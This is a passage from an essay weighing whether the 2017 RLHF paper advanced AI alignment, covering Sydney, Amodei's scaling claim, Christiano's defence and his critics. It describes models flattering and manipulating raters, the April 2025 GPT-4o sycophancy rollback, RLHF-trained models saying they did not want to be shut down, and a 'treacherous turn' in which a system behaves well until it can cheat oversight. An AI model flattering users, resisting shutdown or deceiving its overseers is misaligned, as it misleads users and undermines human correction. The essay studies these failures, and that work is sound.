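An essay in Communications of the ACM listed several other explanations. Microsoft might have found its filter too annoying for a search engine, switched it off to learn what could go wrong, or relied on written instructions to control the model. It might also have reused the RLHF from an older model on a newer one, where it didn't work. In that case, Sydney would show that RLHF is fragile, which is the reverse of Habryka's lesson.

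Sydney also differed from ChatGPT in ways unrelated to either method. It ran on a different model, and it could search the web, where it found articles about its own strange behaviour. It is therefore very weak evidence about RLHF. A company with enough users could run a proper test by training two copies of one model, with the same number of hours of human work on each. One would get RLHF and the other repeated rounds of supervised training on edited answers, and then the public would try to make both misbehave. The test would settle how much RLHF added, but not who else would have invented it.

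### The link to larger models

In a later filmed conversation among Anthropic's founders, Amodei said that RLHF "was the whole reason for scaling these models up". OpenAI's early language models weren't capable enough to train with human feedback, so his team built larger ones. On this account, the 2017 paper helped lead to GPT-3 as well as to the method that made it easier to use.

If Amodei is right, the paper was far more consequential than the argument about ChatGPT suggests. His account also fits an admission by Christiano, who told his critics that the best case for harm was that people motivated by safety had helped to train large language models. Christiano treated that work as separate from RLHF, but in Amodei's account RLHF was the reason for it.

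But "the whole reason" is surely too strong. Another founder immediately added a second motive, that forecasting AI's progress would help people take the team, and safety, seriously. OpenAI's language models also didn't begin with the safety team. Christiano pointed out in the thread that Alec Radford had introduced this kind of pretraining at OpenAI with no connection to alignment. Amodei also runs a company that sells large models and presents itself as a safety laboratory, so an account in which safety required larger models suits him. OpenAI's internal plans from 2018 and 2019 would show how often human feedback came up as a reason for buying more computing power.

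Schulman has suggested that the timing was less fixed than Christiano believes. According to a summary headed *John Schulman: ChatGPT Could Have Been Built in 2018*, he thinks a few people with full hindsight could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If the main obstacle was not knowing what to try, a paper that persuaded people to try something could have changed the timing by years. However, his example assumes hindsight about much more than human feedback.

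### Why Christiano thought it was worth doing

A commenter tried to use Christiano's argument about inevitability against him, saying that safety researchers had gained nothing by building RLHF if others would have built it anyway, and had sped up AI if others wouldn't have. Christiano replied that most work in science and engineering only makes things happen sooner, and that this matters a lot. His defence therefore depends on what safety researchers could do with the extra time.

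He had expected from the start that simple RLHF would run into trouble, partly because it is hard for people to judge the consequences of what an AI system does. A system might also behave well while it is weak and stop once it can get away with it, which alignment researchers call a treacherous turn, and by then it could be too late to correct. But he recalled that most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 had no interest in what would go wrong if the approach worked. They rejected it because they thought human judgments cost too much to train on, an objection the paper removed.

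More ambitious proposals also needed a way to learn a reward from judgments that are expensive to collect. These included debate, which Irving had wanted to try next, and recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. Christiano also thought researchers would learn more from building a basic solution and watching it fail than from predicting its failures, and that the safety community was "taking weak arguments too seriously".

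He believed the result should have redirected other research too. The main advantage of much work on inverse reinforcement learning was that it needed less data, but he thought it drew predictably worse conclusions than RLHF about what people want. Much of that advantage disappears if researchers can collect a few hundred comparisons.

These are good reasons, but Christiano misjudged the timing. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. He called this his big miscalculation. He considered the most convincing argument against the value of his own work to be that safety researchers could have spent the time on something that worked with small models and let other people develop RLHF when it became useful. This argument weakens the case for starting early more than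 anything Habryka said, because starting early achieves little if the next step has to wait for larger models.

Christiano objected to counting all RLHF work as safety work. He warned against "a vague association between 'RLHF progress' and 'alignment progress'", and asked researchers to name the important failure that their work addressed. He was interested in getting correct answers to questions where human judges can't easily spot a wrong one, in faults so rare that they hardly show up in training, and in models that seem to know what people want but do something else.

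### What the critics feared

Many of the objections were to RLHF's commercial success, because making AI more useful makes it more profitable, and profits pay for more powerful systems. Christiano compared holding RLHF back for this reason to opposing a better tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. He also thought a delay would partly undo itself, because people would underestimate what language models could do, spend less on them for a while, and then rush to catch up when they noticed. He would rather see the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, since that leaves less room for sudden growth. This is plausible, but it assumes that catching up would use most of the time gained by the delay, and he offered no measurement of that.

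Critics also worried that RLHF hides problems. A model trained to avoid answers that look bad may still give answers that are bad in ways nobody notices, and its developers may stop looking for them. Christiano answered that researchers can always train a version without RLHF to see the problems it might hide. They can also deliberately use a weak judge, let the model learn to fool it, and have a stronger judge check the results. He doubted that visible faults would have pushed companies to find deeper solutions, because he thought companies would have patched the faults in some cruder way.

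Some commenters preferred models that only predict text, arguing that such a model has no goals of its own, whereas one trained for approval might. Christiano thought this contrast was confused. He argued that most of the changes they blamed on RLHF also appear when a model learns to imitate good answers, and that a model that predicts human writing is already imitating people who have goals. He did grant that imitation is safer in one respect. A model that imitates people won't deliberately do something none of them would do, while a model that seeks a high reward may find a harmful way to get it that nobody had thought of.

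The critics' strongest point was that RLHF trains models to win approval. Evaluators had mistaken a false grasp for a real one in 2017, and Christiano agreed that a model trained with RLHF will probably try to produce whatever people rate highly, even if that means manipulating them. Schulman told Patel that the same property made RLHF feel "very safe" to him, because the model's only goal is to write a message that pleases a person. He was less sure about systems that take many actions with tools, because they might do strange things to reach a result that people like.

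In the thread, critics cited Anthropic's *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, which found that models with more RLHF training more often said they did not want to be shut down. Another reader pointed out that the paper had found similar worrying behaviour in large models without any RLHF. One suggestion was that larger models are better at guessing what the user believes, so flattery becomes possible only above a certain size. RLHF may strengthen these behaviours, but it can't be their only cause.

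OpenAI provided a clearer example in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the update flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened another reward that had limited flattery. The update had done well in the company's automated tests and in trials with users, though some of its expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

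The incident was what the critics had predicted, and it happened in a product with hundreds of millions of users. It is weaker evidence against the 2017 design, in which a paid judge with no personal stake compared two clips against a stated goal. A user pressing a button is often rating an answer about their own plans and may like to be told they are right. But the incident also fits Christiano's argument for building the simple version first, because millions of people saw the fault, and the company could trace it to a particular reward and undo the change within days. None of this would be true of a system that flattered people too skilfully for them to notice.

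By then few researchers defended RLHF as sufficient. In 2023 Casper and colleagues had surveyed its flaws and recommended using it as one layer of protection among several, with outside audits. Christiano's defence of RLHF had never depended on its being sufficient. In the same late footnote he wrote that he still thought RLHF was great, but that people overestimated how differently models behave because of it. Amodei's official biography, Business Roundtable's *Dario Amodei*, makes a larger claim, calling him the co-inventor of RLHF and describing it as a way to align AI systems with human values. But comparisons teach a model which of two answers a person prefers after a short look, and that preference can differ from the person's values, as when the person prefers a flattering answer.

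Whether the paper advanced alignment depends on what researchers can build on it. If debate or AI-assisted judging lets people supervise work they couldn't judge alone, the 2017 experiments were the first step towards something important. Researchers can test this on questions whose answers experts know and the judges don't. Christiano also proposed training a weak AI system under a weak overseer, to see whether it behaves well for a long time and then cheats once it can. If researchers could reliably produce that failure and then fix it, they would have some reason to trust the fix in stronger systems. Several of his critics doubted that the fix would deserve even that much trust, because they expected powerful AI to get its abilities in a different way, an objection that no experiment on weak systems could fully answer.
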